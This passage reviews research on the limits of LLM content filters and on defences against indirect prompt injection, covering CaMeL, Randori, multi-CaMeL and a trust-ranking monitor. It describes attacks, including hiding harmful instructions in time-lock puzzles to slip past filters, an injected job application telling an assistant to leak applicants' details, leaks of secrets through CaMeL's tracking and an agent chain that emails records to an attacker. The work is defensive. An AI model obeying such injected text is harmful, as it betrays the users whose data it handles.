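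4. The filter's verdict therefore reveals whether $M$ stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the filter cannot be perfect.

Making the filter larger or more sophisticated does not help, even if it is itself a language model. Randomizing its decisions does not help either, because a randomized filter will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

A filter must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it were wrong about only finitely many texts, a developer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections. For the same reason, any filter that catches every forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove a similar result for a ban on false statements of arithmetic.

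### What the theorem leaves possible

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. In principle, a table listing the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. But if a model chooses from 100,000 tokens and writes 100 of them, the table needs $10^{500}$ entries. The theorem does not rule out a practical perfect filter for such a model, but it does not help to find one. Time limits can also make a policy decidable. A developer can find out whether a program deletes files within its first million steps by running it for that long on an isolated machine.

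A low error rate is possible too. For any pattern of ordinary use and any small number $\delta$, there is a finite set of texts that covers more than $1-\delta$ of the outputs. A filter that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never misses a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks less than a fraction $\delta$ of outputs. The difficulty is knowing which texts in the set are permitted, since no single algorithm can determine this for every set. So the theorem does not conflict with the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers, and it gives no reason to think that rate is near a limit.

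Low average error still gives little protection against attackers. If a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from attackers, they succeed with probability $\sigma$, and each success does at least $\lambda$ of damage, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda .$$

If 1 use in 1,000 is hostile, 5% of hostile uses succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is at least $50 per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers replace rules of the form "never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. They also caution that blocking more is not always safer, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

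### Earlier limits on filtering

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, had already applied the theory of undecidable problems to filters that judge programs. They also proved that, for texts of limited length, a filter has to block everything or nothing if it must block every text that the user could decode into something forbidden. They assume that the model can write its answer in any code the user describes and that the filter sees only the answer. Any permitted text, such as a weather report, could then be the coded form of a forbidden one, such as a weapon recipe.

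Glukhov and colleagues say this result would not apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also argue that users can combine permitted answers into forbidden content, but concede that users must know how the answers fit together. For example, anyone can spell out a recipe with the letters of the alphabet, but only if they already know the recipe. The researchers accept that undecidable cases may be rare and that attackers may not be able to find them reliably.

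Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters that run much faster than the model they protect can miss harmful prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known, large amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that go into writing an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, so it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

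The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide them. It also constructs a model that looks for puzzles and obeys them, which Ball and colleagues admit may seem contrived. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. This is a fair point about regulators but weaker evidence about a company filtering its own model. The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to a probe that reads the model's activations.

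A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters with more computing time than the model. It applies only when the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in a business plan whose damage appears only later, so it does not cover an answer that openly explains how to make a weapon.

### Hostile text from third parties

*CounterSteer* used steering to resist indirect prompt injection, an attack that can harm honest users. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise job applications, and one application contains an instruction to send the other applicants' details to a stranger. The model reads the manager's request and the injected instruction as one stream of text and may obey both.

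Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or use spotlighting to mark untrusted text. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that these defences are limited because whether it is right to send information somewhere depends on the context. For example, a patient's record may go to a specialist but not to an advertiser. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate, and that rules strict enough to prevent this will also block legitimate transfers.

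That argument seems strong against any defence that has to judge what a text means. It is much weaker against a system that decides what is allowed without reading the text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives this response.

### Non-interference

Shkolnikov ranks four sources of text by how far the system trusts them: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and material from the web. A small conventional program, the monitor, ranks each text by the channel it arrives through, so an attacker cannot raise a web page's rank by writing that it comes from the operator. Anything derived from several sources takes the lowest of their ranks. The monitor takes the task from the highest-ranked source and allows an outside action only if every input that controls the action ranks high enough.

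The aim is non-interference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs never changes what the system is authorised to do. Let $h$ be the trusted inputs, $\ell$ the untrusted ones, and $A(h,\ell)$ the task and actions that the monitor authorises. Then

$$A(h,\ell) = A(h,\ell') \qquad \text{for all } h, \ell, \ell'.$$

Shkolnikov proved this by checking all 8,729 arrangements of ranks up to a certain size, then showing that larger arrangements follow the same pattern. An exhaustive check is feasible because the monitor uses only ranks, of which there are four, whereas a filter must handle an unlimited number of possible texts.

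The system also includes a defence for the answer, but with no guarantee. The model first rewrites each untrusted text as plain facts without commands, then receives the results in labelled blocks. On a fixed set of attacks against Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share resisted from 27% to 94%, while the score for ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. When attackers adapted to the defence, the system still resisted 87% of their attacks. The drop from 94% could be chance, since there were only 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker.

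None of the 12 attempts to authorise a forbidden action succeeded. That alone is weak evidence, since zero successes in 12 tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 22%. The proof is much stronger and holds even if the model is untrustworthy, but it depends on trusting the operator, the program that labels the channels, the monitor, and the software that carries out actions. If a developer mislabels a web page as the operator's instructions, the monitor will treat the attacker as the operator.

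The attacks that got through changed only the system's answer. In one, it replied to a request for a summary with a haiku. Other changes could do serious damage even if the system takes no unauthorised action, for example if a manager acts on a false figure. In a separate test with planted false facts, the system kept them out of its answers 82% of the time with the defence and 67% without it, but the sample was too small to show that the defence helped.

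### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, an earlier design from 2025, protects agents that use tools such as email or a bank account. It divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists every step. The second reads untrusted material and returns results, such as a date or a summary, but cannot use tools. Hidden instructions in a document therefore cannot add a step to the program.

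They can still corrupt the data within a step, for example by changing the account number on a payment, so CaMeL also labels each value with its origin and checks the label against a security policy before sensitive actions. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the drawbacks of these checks on 16 banking tasks, running each three times. They also tested Randori, an agent they built with similar protections. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

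| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. Adding the checks stopped the rest, but CaMeL then completed only a little over half as many tasks as it did without them. On these figures, the checks seem not worth the lost tasks, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapted might exploit the gap that the checks close more often.

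Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill described in a file. For these tasks, Randori lets the first model declare exceptions, specifying which untrusted data to accept before the agent reads anything. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited these exceptions. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without the exceptions, Randori blocked the attack, but it completed 30 tasks instead of 36 when run with another model, Qwen3.7-plus. A system that checks only a file's origin cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same place.

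Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a line of the program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the line runs. If the program skips the line, the unchanged variable looks public, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Each such leak reveals one yes-or-no fact, but CaMeL's retry mechanism could let an attacker repeat it until the whole secret is out. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Randori has a proof, checked in the language Lean, of a form of non-interference for the program that runs the agent. That proof still allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes, and it does not protect data that the plan treats as trusted.

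### Protected agents that call each other

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without the optional policy checks. A coordinator asked a second agent to fetch database records, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated a hostile instruction in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the records to the attacker.

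Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate the danger, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

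### When the harm is the answer

Actions are easier to control than text, as the file-deleting program shows. No filter can always predict from a program's code whether it will delete files, but a monitor that watches the program run can stop it just before it does. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can perfectly enforce any list of forbidden actions, provided it observes every action and can stop each one. Someone still has to write the list, and some harm comes from ordinary actions, such as saving a file with dangerous contents.

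If the harm lies in giving someone a text, the monitor has to control the delivery of that text. To do so, it must judge the text first, so it has the same limits as a filter.

If the assistant for IT staff in the first section could also test servers for weaknesses, a monitor could restrict it to the firm's own machines, no matter how a request was worded. But the monitor could not stop an employee from asking for attack code and running it at home. Instructions for making a weapon can also be used outside the monitor's control, so a developer who wants to withhold them still needs the model to refuse or a filter to block them.

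CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. It protects the user's request from hostile documents, but does not help when the request itself is hostile. Shkolnikov ranks users below the operator, so a user cannot authorise an action that requires the operator's rank. But the user can still ask for a harmful answer, and the proof does not cover the model's replies.
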